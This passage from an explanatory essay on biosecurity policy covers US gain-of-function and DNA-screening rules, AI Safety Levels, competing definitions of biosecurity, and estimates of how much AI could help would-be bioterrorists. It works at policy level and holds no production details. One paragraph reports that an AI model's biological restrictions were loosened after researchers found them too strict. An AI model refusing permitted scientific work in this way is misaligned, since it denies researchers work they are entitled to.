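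The policy counts an "information hazard" as a possible negative consequence, so the danger of the knowledge itself can be part of the reason to refuse funding. Yet the policy doesn't ban research done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in this field but has not banned its use in hazardous biological projects.

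Allen Segal of ASM, the American microbiologists' society, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards getting other countries to meet US standards. But he said the US should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce the risk of an accident, which is a large part of what worries people about this research, but they wouldn't do much to stop someone misusing published results. A ban on funding deals with both risks, but it also gives up whatever the research would have taught, and privately funded work can continue for now.

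By mid-November 2026 the policy was in place, but much of what was needed to carry it out was not. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had announced in July that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for researchers with entries up to November 16, still showed them as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue that guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline would be either November 17 or mid-January 2027. Until the guidance and the review body both exist, scientists with paused projects can't find out whether their work is forbidden or only needs a review.

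### Containment levels for AI

In 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels, as part of its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The more harm a model could do, the higher its level and the stricter the precautions the company has to take. A level 2 model might give out some dangerous information, but nothing much more useful than a search engine would provide. A level 3 model could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic first applied level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

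The comparison works well in some respects. Biologists don't wear pressurised suits to handle baker's yeast, and it would be wasteful to guard a weak AI model like a dangerous one. Under both systems, precautions should be ready before the hazardous work begins. Theft is a serious worry in both cases because a thief could copy a stolen model indefinitely, and a stolen virus can multiply.

The name is misleading, however, because biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents. Anthropic's level 3 protections are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model or stealing it, which makes them closer to laboratory biosecurity. A laboratory also tries to contain its microbes, whereas an AI company releases its models to millions of customers and tries to block only the harmful uses. The nearest biological equivalent might be a company that sells a useful microbe to the public and checks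 what each buyer does with it.

AI models are also harder to assign to a level than pathogens are. Biologists can draw on decades of infections to judge how deadly a virus is and how it spreads. AI developers have to estimate what a new model could help someone do, usually from tests they run before release, and the model may turn out to be more capable than those tests suggested. A newly engineered virus is similarly hard to assess, so the analogy fits gain-of-function research better than work with the familiar pathogens that most laboratories handle.

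The two sets of levels also differ in who controls them. US health agencies publish the biosafety levels, and a laboratory that ignores them can lose its federal funding or its permission to hold select agents. Anthropic wrote its own levels and decides which one applies to each of its models.

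## Deliberate attacks only, or every kind of outbreak

People who use "biosecurity" for protection against dangerous outbreaks disagree about which outbreaks count. NTI counts only deliberate ones and treats accidents as a matter of biosafety. *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (Koblentz 2010) defends a definition that also includes natural and accidental outbreaks.

In the broad sense, COVID-19 was a biosecurity failure whether the virus reached people from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, which governments and scientists still dispute. NTI's definition includes an attempt to murder one person with ricin but excludes this pandemic, which killed millions of people, because even a laboratory leak would have been an accident.

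With this definition, NTI was describing its own field of work, not ranking threats by size. It thinks the farm and laboratory definitions overlook how advances in biology are making organisms easier to engineer. For example, CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, made it much easier to cut and paste DNA. A definition based on misuse can stay the same as the technology changes, and NTI says this flexibility let it bring AI into its work. NTI also works to reduce accidental releases, so its work is broader than its definition.

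Koblentz takes his definition from the US National Academies of Sciences. It covers careless and malicious uses of biological agents and biotechnology, plus "outbreaks of newly emergent and epidemic disease", in plants and animals as well as people. He accepts that farmers and laboratory managers won't give up their own meanings, and that a word that covers so much could make it harder for governments to set priorities. He suggests that people who mean something narrower should add an adjective, as in "laboratory biosecurity".

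### Who causes the threat, and who is at risk

People often arrange biological threats along a line from natural to accidental to deliberate. Koblentz thinks the line works as a list but not as a tool for analysis. It puts a government with a weapons programme, a terrorist group and a poisoner in the same place, although they differ greatly in capabilities and aims. It also groups together all natural diseases, from a pandemic that could destabilise a country to infections that kill people every day but threaten no government.

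His alternative sorts threats by who or what causes them and by who is most at risk.

| Source of the threat | Mainly a threat to states | Mainly a threat to individuals, communities and societies |
|---|---|---|
| States | Biological warfare against other states | Attacks on rebels and dissidents |
| Terrorists, criminals and scientists | Bioterrorism, dual-use research | Crimes using pathogens or toxins, laboratory accidents |
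| Nature | Pandemics, such as influenza and HIV/AIDS | Everyday infectious diseases and smaller epidemics |

Koblentz found only two confirmed cases of biological attacks in modern wars between states. Germany sabotaged draft animals bound for the Allies in the First World War, and Japan attacked Chinese soldiers and civilians between 1939 and 1942. Later, governments used biological weapons against people who could not retaliate in kind. Rhodesia used them on rebels in the late 1970s, South Africa on rebels and anti-apartheid activists in the 1980s, and Bulgaria on two dissidents in 1978. Criminal cases have been smaller still. In 2009, US prosecutors charged a Chicago-area man with obtaining puffer fish toxin to kill his wife and collect $20 million in life insurance.

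The table helps show which institution might deal with a threat. For example, diplomats and armies can deter a state but not influenza. The table is less useful for separating deliberate harm from other harm, because it doesn't sort threats by intent. Crimes and laboratory accidents share a box, although NTI would call only the crimes a biosecurity problem. Koblentz also discusses the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak under laboratory accidents, in the row for scientists and other nonstate actors, even though the laboratory belonged to the Soviet military.

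Some of the placements depend on disputed evidence. In 2000 the UN Security Council debated HIV/AIDS, the first time it had taken up a health issue as a threat to international security. Many people feared that the disease would deplete armies, weaken peacekeeping and topple governments. By 2010 most of this had not happened, and Stefan Elbe, a scholar who had helped make the case, had decided that it was better understood as a threat to people than to states. Koblentz still classed HIV/AIDS as a threat to states because he was recording the dominant view. He also considers "nature" a misnomer, since human behaviour so strongly influences how diseases emerge and spread.

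### What governments and funders mean

Governments mostly choose the broad scope, though they don't all call it biosecurity. The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy covers serious threats to people, animals and plants, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Its four parts are to understand, prevent, detect and respond. The government planned a biosurveillance network, which would be useful in any outbreak, and a microbial forensics consortium to help trace the source of an outbreak.

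The American word for the broad scope is "biodefense". The American Hospital Association's notice *Administration unveils biodefense strategy* (2018) quotes the first Trump administration's promise to address the "full range of biological threats". The Biden administration's update, the *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), also covers incidents "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate".

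The 2022 strategy apparently had no successor by September 2026. That month the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called on the second Trump administration to revise it to reflect changes in the threat. The administration has instead issued narrower policies, on gain-of-function research in July 2026 and on synthesis screening in November.

The White House also has fewer people to carry out a broad strategy. Under President Biden, as many as 30 of its staff worked on biological security, according to former officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). After the cuts of 2025, there were times when nobody there worked on it full-time. No single federal agency has ever been responsible for the whole field, so those staff did much of the coordinating between the agencies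 that each handle a part. The Atlantic Council sees some sense in the administration's decision to move pandemic work into the National Security Council, which already handled other biodefense, but it agrees that the White House has too few people working on either.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is broader than either country's strategy. It covers epidemics among people, animals and plants, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, invasive species, antimicrobial resistance, bioterrorism and biological weapons. It also covers the security of human genetic resources, such as collections of Chinese citizens' DNA. A foreign company that took genetic samples out of China without permission could therefore break a biosecurity law without making anyone ill. Neither NTI's definition nor Koblentz's would normally cover such a case.

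In the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, people often use a label that covers every kind of outbreak but give priority to engineered pathogens. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with close ties to the movement, makes grants under the heading "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is interested in pandemics of every origin but worries most about engineered ones, because they could be worse than anything in nature. Scharfman and Strahle also give engineered pathogens priority over natural ones. They sort the defences into four layers (delay, detect, withstand and combat), most of which would also help against a natural pandemic.

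A funder with these priorities might support cleaner air in schools mainly to guard against a rare catastrophe, while a school nurse might support it to reduce flu. They could agree on the ventilation system but disagree about how much to spend, because the nurse would estimate the benefits from sick days and the funder from the chance of an extreme pandemic.

### The argument for one field

The usual argument for the broad definition has two premises and a conclusion:

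1. Outbreaks of different origin look alike at first.
2. The same defences work against all of them.
3. So one field should cover all of them.

Deliberate outbreaks can be hard to tell from natural or accidental ones. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in a small Oregon town with *Salmonella*, and about 750 people fell ill. Health investigators thought restaurant workers had probably spread the bacteria through poor hygiene. The attack was uncovered about a year later, after the guru accused some of his followers. In 2001 the US health secretary at first suggested that the first victim of the anthrax letters might have caught the disease naturally, and mentioned that he had drunk from a stream.

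Some attacks are obvious from the start, for instance because the attacker boasts about them. But when the cause of an outbreak is unclear, doctors have to treat patients and try to stop the disease spreading before they find out what caused it.

The claim about shared defences is harder to assess, because it depends on the defence. The table takes seven of them in turn.

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Accidental outbreak | Deliberate outbreak |
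|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | Can delay arrival, and keep out some pests and animal diseases | Can delay spread from abroad | Can delay spread and catch some smuggling, but not an attacker already in the country |
| Laboratory oversight | Little effect | One of the main defences | Helps against theft and insiders, but not against a government that runs the laboratory |
| Synthesis screening | No direct effect | Small effect | Makes it harder to obtain dangerous DNA |
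| AI model safeguards | No direct effect, and may slow useful research | Small effect | Make it harder to get dangerous help |
| Biosurveillance | Helps | Helps | Helps, though an unfamiliar agent may be harder to recognise |
| Vaccines | Help if they match the pathogen | Help if they match | Help if they match, though an attacker may choose an agent with that in mind |
| Clean indoor air | Helps against airborne disease | Helps against airborne disease | Helps against airborne disease |

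Border officials can inspect goods and test or quarantine travellers, but these measures usually delay a human disease rather than keep it out permanently. Koblentz notes that SARS reached five countries within 24 hours of emerging from rural China in February 2003. Border controls work better against animal and plant diseases, partly because livestock and fruit cross borders less freely than people do and officials can ban whole categories of goods.

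Laboratory oversight uses containment, inventories and vetting to guard against accidents and theft. It does almost nothing to stop a virus from passing between bats and people in a forest, although safe laboratories help officials diagnose the people who fall ill.

In synthesis screening, a supplier compares the DNA sequence ordered with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Edward You recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that the officials behind the 2010 US guidance wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. They made more progress on what people were ordering, because they knew more about biology than about human behaviour. As a side benefit, screening may occasionally prevent an accident by keeping a dangerous sequence away from a laboratory that isn't equipped for it.

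AI model safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and giving only trusted users access to the most capable versions. These safeguards can hinder legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A restriction that delays a vaccine project could leave people slightly less safe from natural disease, even if it makes an attack less likely.

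Biosurveillance means routinely collecting health and environmental data to detect outbreaks early. Clinics report unusual illnesses, laboratories sequence samples from patients, and cities test wastewater for viruses. A sudden cluster of pneumonia is worth investigating whatever caused it, which is why Koblentz considers better disease surveillance one of the most promising investments. But surveillance designed only for attacks can be a poor investment. The US BioWatch programme has sampled the air in major cities since 2003 for a small number of agents that terrorists might release, and many experts would like to replace it.

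Vaccines prepare the immune system to recognise a pathogen before it arrives. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so the smallpox vaccine's only remaining use against that disease is to protect people from accidents and attacks. Flu vaccine is mostly for natural outbreaks. For a new pathogen, speed matters more than stockpiles, and the 2022 US strategy aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days.

Clean indoor air comes from ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light that kills microbes. It helps even if nobody has identified the pathogen, which makes it unusually useful against unexpected ones. But it would not have protected the diners in Oregon, who were infected through food, and it can't protect rice crops.

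The premise about shared defences is therefore roughly half true. Measures that find or limit an outbreak usually work whatever its origin, but measures that prevent one usually depend on how it would start. Order screening and access controls, for example, can't stop a virus from jumping from a duck to a farmer. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) reflects this difference in its proposals for the United States. It puts AI safeguards and synthesis screening under prevention, while its section on detection uses COVID-19 as a test of existing monitoring systems, even though the report is largely about the threat from new technology.

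The two kinds of measure can still support each other. If a country can detect an outbreak quickly and keep its hospitals and factories running, an attacker has less to gain from causing one. A vaccine programme designed for flu might therefore deter an attack, though this would be hard to prove.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the first steps to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and federal guidance followed in 2010.

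The US government is now making screening a condition of federal research money. The Biden administration had already set such a condition, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government page on the earlier rules. The May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

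NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will now test the suppliers, whereas the earlier rules relied more on them to vouch for themselves.

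A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The rules come into force in stages and will apply in full from October 2027, and NIST has a lot to do before then. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that funding for NIST's work is certain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science.

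The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could change it. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would put screening into law, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one bill that covers every supplier. The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by leaders of American DNA makers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

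The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission included mandatory screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts this as progress, but the proposal is not law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Sentinel Bio, a private funder, has a goal that also depends on companies in many countries. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate users to buy (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). All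 of this is biosecurity in NTI's sense. A health minister who used the word broadly could leave synthesis screening to someone else and still have many other biosecurity duties.

### Mauroni's objection

Even where the same defences work against every kind of outbreak, it doesn't follow that one field should cover them all. Ambulance crews treat victims of both car crashes and stabbings, but that is no reason for road safety and murder investigation to share a budget. Koblentz himself accepts that enthusiasts usually overstate how much the defences have in common.

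His better argument is that people working in a single field can notice when protection against one threat increases another. After 2001 the United States paid for many new high-containment laboratories to defend against bioterrorism. More people then handled dangerous pathogens, which increased the chance of an accident or another insider attack. Other governments might also have seen the research as cover for a weapons programme and started their own. An official who thought only about terrorists could easily have missed these dangers. This is a good reason for someone to look at all the risks together, but they could still have separate names and budgets.

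Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, objects to the broad terms themselves. In the United States, he counts five separate jobs. Public health agencies prevent disease, police and emergency services respond to bioterrorism, the armed forces protect their own troops from biological weapons, laboratory directors prevent accidental releases, and farmers protect food and livestock. Different agencies do these jobs, and different committees in Congress pay for them. "You mix up the terms, then resources are wasted," he writes in Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*

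His example is the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme. He thinks it would be a mistake for the programme to spend its money on natural outbreaks and on testing wastewater at military sites, and says this is already happening because nobody objects. He suspects that public health experts adopted the word "biodefense" to get more funding. He wants "biosecurity" to have a much narrower meaning than NTI's, covering only research laboratories and agriculture. In a laboratory, he says, it is about "locks and access and accountability", not preventing the use of biological weapons.

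Mauroni considers attacks and laboratory accidents tiny threats compared with natural disease, and he isn't calling for more money for defence against weapons. Junaid Nabi, a physician and researcher, argues more clearly in *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) that broad terms lead to the neglect of weapons. He thinks it made sense to treat pandemics and weapons as one problem when both involved pathogens with similar natural limits, but he fears that attackers could now use AI to design agents that get past defences built for natural disease. He also points out that only a deliberate attack requires investigators to work out who did it so that the government can respond.

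Nabi contrasts about $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2024 with a proposed 35% cut to the small federal centre that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because vaccines and hospitals cost far more than testing AI models, and a large gap would exist even if the government worried equally about both problems. The comparison also leaves out most of what the military and the intelligence agencies spend. Mauroni cites the same $20 billion and thinks the balance is appropriate. Both men agree that the terms are confused, but clearer terms would not settle which threat deserves more money.

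A broad strategy can leave weapons programmes unexamined if officials treat disease surveillance as a substitute for intelligence, because wastewater tests won't show whether a government is filling warheads. The Sverdlovsk outbreak gave Western governments a clue about the Soviet programme, but they learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. The Atlantic Council says Russia and North Korea have active weapons programmes today, and calls for more intelligence work as well as better preparation for outbreaks. Mauroni would leave intelligence work to the agencies that already do it, and opposes bringing back a special centre for it.

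People who want shared defences have a good argument that the money spent on them is useful even if no attack comes. Koblentz points out that a detector for smuggled nuclear material has only one use, while a better public health laboratory helps its country every year. Staff also get better at using equipment that they use often, so a hospital that has practised on flu will probably cope better with an attack than one that has kept its equipment in a cupboard since the last drill. In 王's account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness for pandemics of natural or human origin.

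The study Mauroni was criticising takes this side. A group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote it, and The Republic of Agora (2026) reposted it. The group wants a White House office to coordinate spending on all three kinds of outbreak. It notes that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one. The group takes this as a reason to try harder, while Mauroni thinks it shows that Congress likes separate budgets for separate groups and won't give them up.

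Money doesn't always shift towards natural disease. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government asked health departments to vaccinate 500,000 health workers against smallpox because it feared an attack, not because of public health assessments of the vaccine's risks and benefits. Fewer than 40,000 people received the vaccine before the programme stopped.

Calling a disease a security threat may attract money, although Mauroni suggests it doesn't. After the UN Security Council took up HIV/AIDS, international spending on the disease in developing countries rose from $1.5 billion in 2000 to $10 billion in 2007. The head of the UN's AIDS programme credited much of the increase to the security framing, though activists and cheaper drugs surely mattered too.

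Mauroni concedes that doctors respond to natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks in much the same way, and that communities recover from them similarly. That fits the table of measures fairly well. His five jobs differ most before an outbreak and least during one. He is also willing to use "biopreparedness" as a name for the whole. Much of the dispute is therefore about which word should have the broad meaning, and the rest is about whether one office should control the budget.

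The armed forces and civilian medicine already share some work. *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026) mentions an agreement between the Pentagon and NIH to develop treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment together. Budget writers could avoid some of the argument by naming what the money pays for. "Wastewater testing at military bases" is clearer than "biodefense", and a member of Congress could decide whether to fund it without first settling what biosecurity means.

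### AI for detection and response

The broad meaning also changes what counts as "AI and biosecurity". An AI system that helps hospitals prepare for winter flu counts in the broad sense, but in NTI's sense it would count only if it also helped protect people from attacks. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to the commission's list of technology priorities. The commission wants the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, new treatments and vaccines, and tracing the source of an outbreak, as well as in safeguards against misuse.

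In surveillance, a model can estimate how many people in each area usually visit a doctor with a fever at a given time of year, then alert officials when the number is unexpectedly high. But false alarms are a problem. If a system checks 3,000 counties every day and wrongly flags a normal county once in every thousand checks, officials would get about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year, and might start to ignore the alerts. More data, such as wastewater tests and pharmacy sales, can help, but somebody still has to visit the clinic, take samples and find out what is making people ill.

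AI can also speed up the search for treatments. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon is preparing for new forms of the coronavirus by using AI to analyse billions of small changes to antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise a virus. OpenAI hopes to give government officials Rosalind, a special version of its GPT model for biological defence.

Some of this work protects mainly against deliberate misuse. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported using AI to design digital versions of toxins that existing screening software missed, and then helping to fix the software. Nabi reports that the updated methods caught 97% of the designs. The work shows that defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses in screening.

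It is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Scharfman and Strahle expect it to help attackers faster, because defenders depend on physical infrastructure that can't grow as quickly as software improves. Attackers also have to do physical work, but defenders usually have to do it for a whole population. AI might find a promising antibody within days, but a company would still need to test it on people, make millions of doses and get them to hospitals. Governments can do some of that preparation before anyone knows which pathogen is coming, by building factories and planning trials.

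## The worry about AI: help for people who want to cause an epidemic

The worry about AI-enabled biological misuse comes from a short argument:

1. Some people want to kill on a huge scale.
2. Most of them can't cause an epidemic because they lack the skill.
3. AI can supply the skill.
4. So a deliberate epidemic becomes more likely.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He thinks that ability and motive seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could make and release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and such people rarely want to commit mass murder. A "disturbed loner" may want to but lacks the ability. Amodei fears that AI could give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He doubts that an attack would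 happen as soon as it became possible, but he worries that, across millions of people and a few years, somebody would try it and succeed.

Amodei's company gains from a reputation for powerful models and could lose from strict rules about them, so he has reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down. Readers can check each step of the argument without trusting him.

### Objections to each step

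Very few people want to start an epidemic. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim says in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Even terrorists have reasons to avoid infectious disease, because it could kill them and their supporters and they can't aim it at chosen victims. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti's 2025 study for the research organisation GovAI.

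A related objection, which Amodei considers the best one to his view, is that most individual attackers are disturbed and may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI system guiding them. He replies that the 9/11 hijackers were patient, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true, but how rare the motive is still determines whether to expect an attack within ten years or a thousand.

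Biological attacks are rare even though many people have relevant skills, which suggests that lack of skill may not be the main thing preventing them. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide from 1970 to 2019.

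This is good evidence that most biologists are harmless, but weaker evidence about everyone else. If Amodei is right, people who finish doctorates are unusually unlikely to want to commit mass murder. Many of them also couldn't make a dangerous virus. Righetti estimates that only about 2,600 Americans a year earn doctorates with the relevant laboratory experience, and perhaps a fifth of people with such doctorates could make one.

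AI may not be able to supply skill that depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly about how much of it an attacker would need. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses.

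Amodei compares the help he has in mind to technical support. A model would guide someone through the work over weeks or months and suggest fixes when something went wrong. He says that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. However, a trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from models of that period.

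Even if AI supplies the skill, other things can stop an attacker. The AI model may refuse to help, a DNA supplier may reject the order, the police may notice, or the virus may not spread. Writing in January 2026, before the new federal policy on synthesis screening, Amodei wanted these defences but doubted they were strong enough without safeguards on AI. He cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained DNA from the 1918 flu virus, though some people in the industry disputed the study's methods.

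These objections don't refute the argument, but they show that someone can accept its conclusion and still think the risk is small. "More likely" could mean that an epidemic expected once in 10,000 years is now expected once in 5,000.

### Two cults

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is probably the best historical example for people who share Amodei's worry. It wanted to kill large numbers of people and, by one estimate that Righetti cites, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological weapons, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed. Contamination may have ruined the toxin.

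The cult then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It released the sarin much more crudely than it had planned. Transformer reports that the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands.

Aum's failure supports the claim that lack of skill has prevented biological attacks. But its members included trained scientists, so a shortage of textbook knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. They might have learned about contamination from an AI model, but they would still have had to work carefully to avoid it. Aum also switched weapons instead of giving up. If AI made biological weapons easier to make, some attackers who would otherwise have used gas or explosives might choose disease, and the harm could increase even if the number of attacks didn't.

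In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon to make voters too ill to vote in a county election, so that their own candidates would win. Their commune had a medical laboratory that could buy bacteria from an ordinary supplier, and a nurse helped run the plot. About 45 people went to hospital and nobody died. A chatbot would have made little difference to a group like this, because the attack was simple and they already knew how to carry it out.

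### What counts as uplift

Uplift is a comparison between two chances of success:

*uplift = chance of success with the AI system − chance of success without it*

Both sides of the comparison must have the same person, task, time, money and other resources, such as textbooks, search engines and helpful friends.

It also matters whether people report uplift as a difference or a ratio. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the chance of success, and so does going from 20% to 40%, but the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 20. Amodei's "doubling or tripling" could describe either. A large ratio can therefore sound frightening even when the starting chance was tiny.

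The resources an attacker already has include other AI systems, which complicates a company's assessment of its own models. If three companies sell equally helpful models, withdrawing one would make almost no difference to an attacker, but withdrawing all three might make a difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) therefore assesses both the risk that the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

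Any claim about uplift should answer four questions:

- Who gets the help: a novice, a trained biologist or a state programme?
- Does it concern a known agent, an enhanced one or a new one?
- Does it come from a chatbot, a biological design tool or a combination?
- Does it help with planning, acquisition, production or release?

Novices have the most to gain from AI because they start with the least skill. In one exercise that Righetti cites, experts estimated that novices had at most a 5% chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen, while highly skilled individuals had a 55–75% chance. A state programme can hire virologists, so it has little need for basic instruction, but it might benefit from a model that speeds up original research. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

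An attacker who uses a known agent is trying to repeat what nature or other scientists have already done. Enhancing an agent or designing a new one is much harder, partly because nobody can be sure how it will behave outside the laboratory. Amodei's most extreme example of a new agent is mirror life, which doesn't exist yet. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, so other living things might be unable to digest it or fight it off. In 2024, a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria could become possible within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI might shorten that time, but only with models far more capable than those available when he wrote.

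Design tools are usually harder for beginners to use than chatbots. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, tried the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. The reporter looked up a familiar protein and soon got lost in the technical labels. Chat interfaces are already making design tools easier to use, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to operate several of them and explain the results in plain language. Many design tools are also free for anyone to download, so their developers can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous.

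Help with one stage may be of little use if the attacker fails at another. Aum, for example, made sarin but released it badly. Most tests of AI models focus on designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well. Righetti's interviewees thought of the barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing one slice increases the risk somewhat, and removing two can increase it far more than twice as much.

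### An invented calculation

A small calculation can show why the number of novices matters so much. All of its figures are invented.

Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill to attempt an attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and that 5% of attempts cause an epidemic. That gives 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05 = 0.005 epidemics a year, or one every 200 years. If AI adds 10 million novices who try at the same rate, the new rate of epidemics depends on how often they succeed.

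| Novices' success rate | Epidemics they add per year | Total per year | Average time between epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.055 | 18 years |
| 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 0% | 0 | 0.005 | 200 years |

If the novices' success rate is 0.5%, they are a tenth as likely to succeed as the experts, but they cause ten times as many epidemics because there are a hundred times as many of them. The chance of at least one epidemic in a decade then rises from about 5% to 42%. If their success rate is 0.05%, the risk only doubles.

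Researchers would struggle to tell these cases apart by experiment. If they gave an AI system to 75 novices whose true success rate was 0.5%, they would expect fewer than one success. A trial in which nobody succeeded could rule out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter across 10 million people.

The figures also imply ten attempts by novices every year, which is probably too many. Righetti found a database that lists only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, though it may miss cases that never became public. If novices made one attempt a year instead of ten, they would add a tenth as many epidemics.

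### GovAI's model of lone attackers

Righetti multiplies estimates in the same way, basing them on past attacks, surveys and interviews. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. In the AI scenario, an AI system adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a flu virus in a laboratory, and also helps with planning an attack. The scenario assumes nobody adds new safeguards.

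| Central estimate | Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | People with science or engineering degrees | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory, today | 20% | 1% | 0.05–0.1% |
| Could make it, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, could overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
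| Would try each year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, AI scenario | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Some of Righetti's tables label the fourth row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the text makes clear that it is the share who would succeed.

Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20%. The resulting chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year today, or about one every 700 years, and about 1% a year in the AI scenario. These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02–1.4% today and 0.15–13% in the AI scenario.

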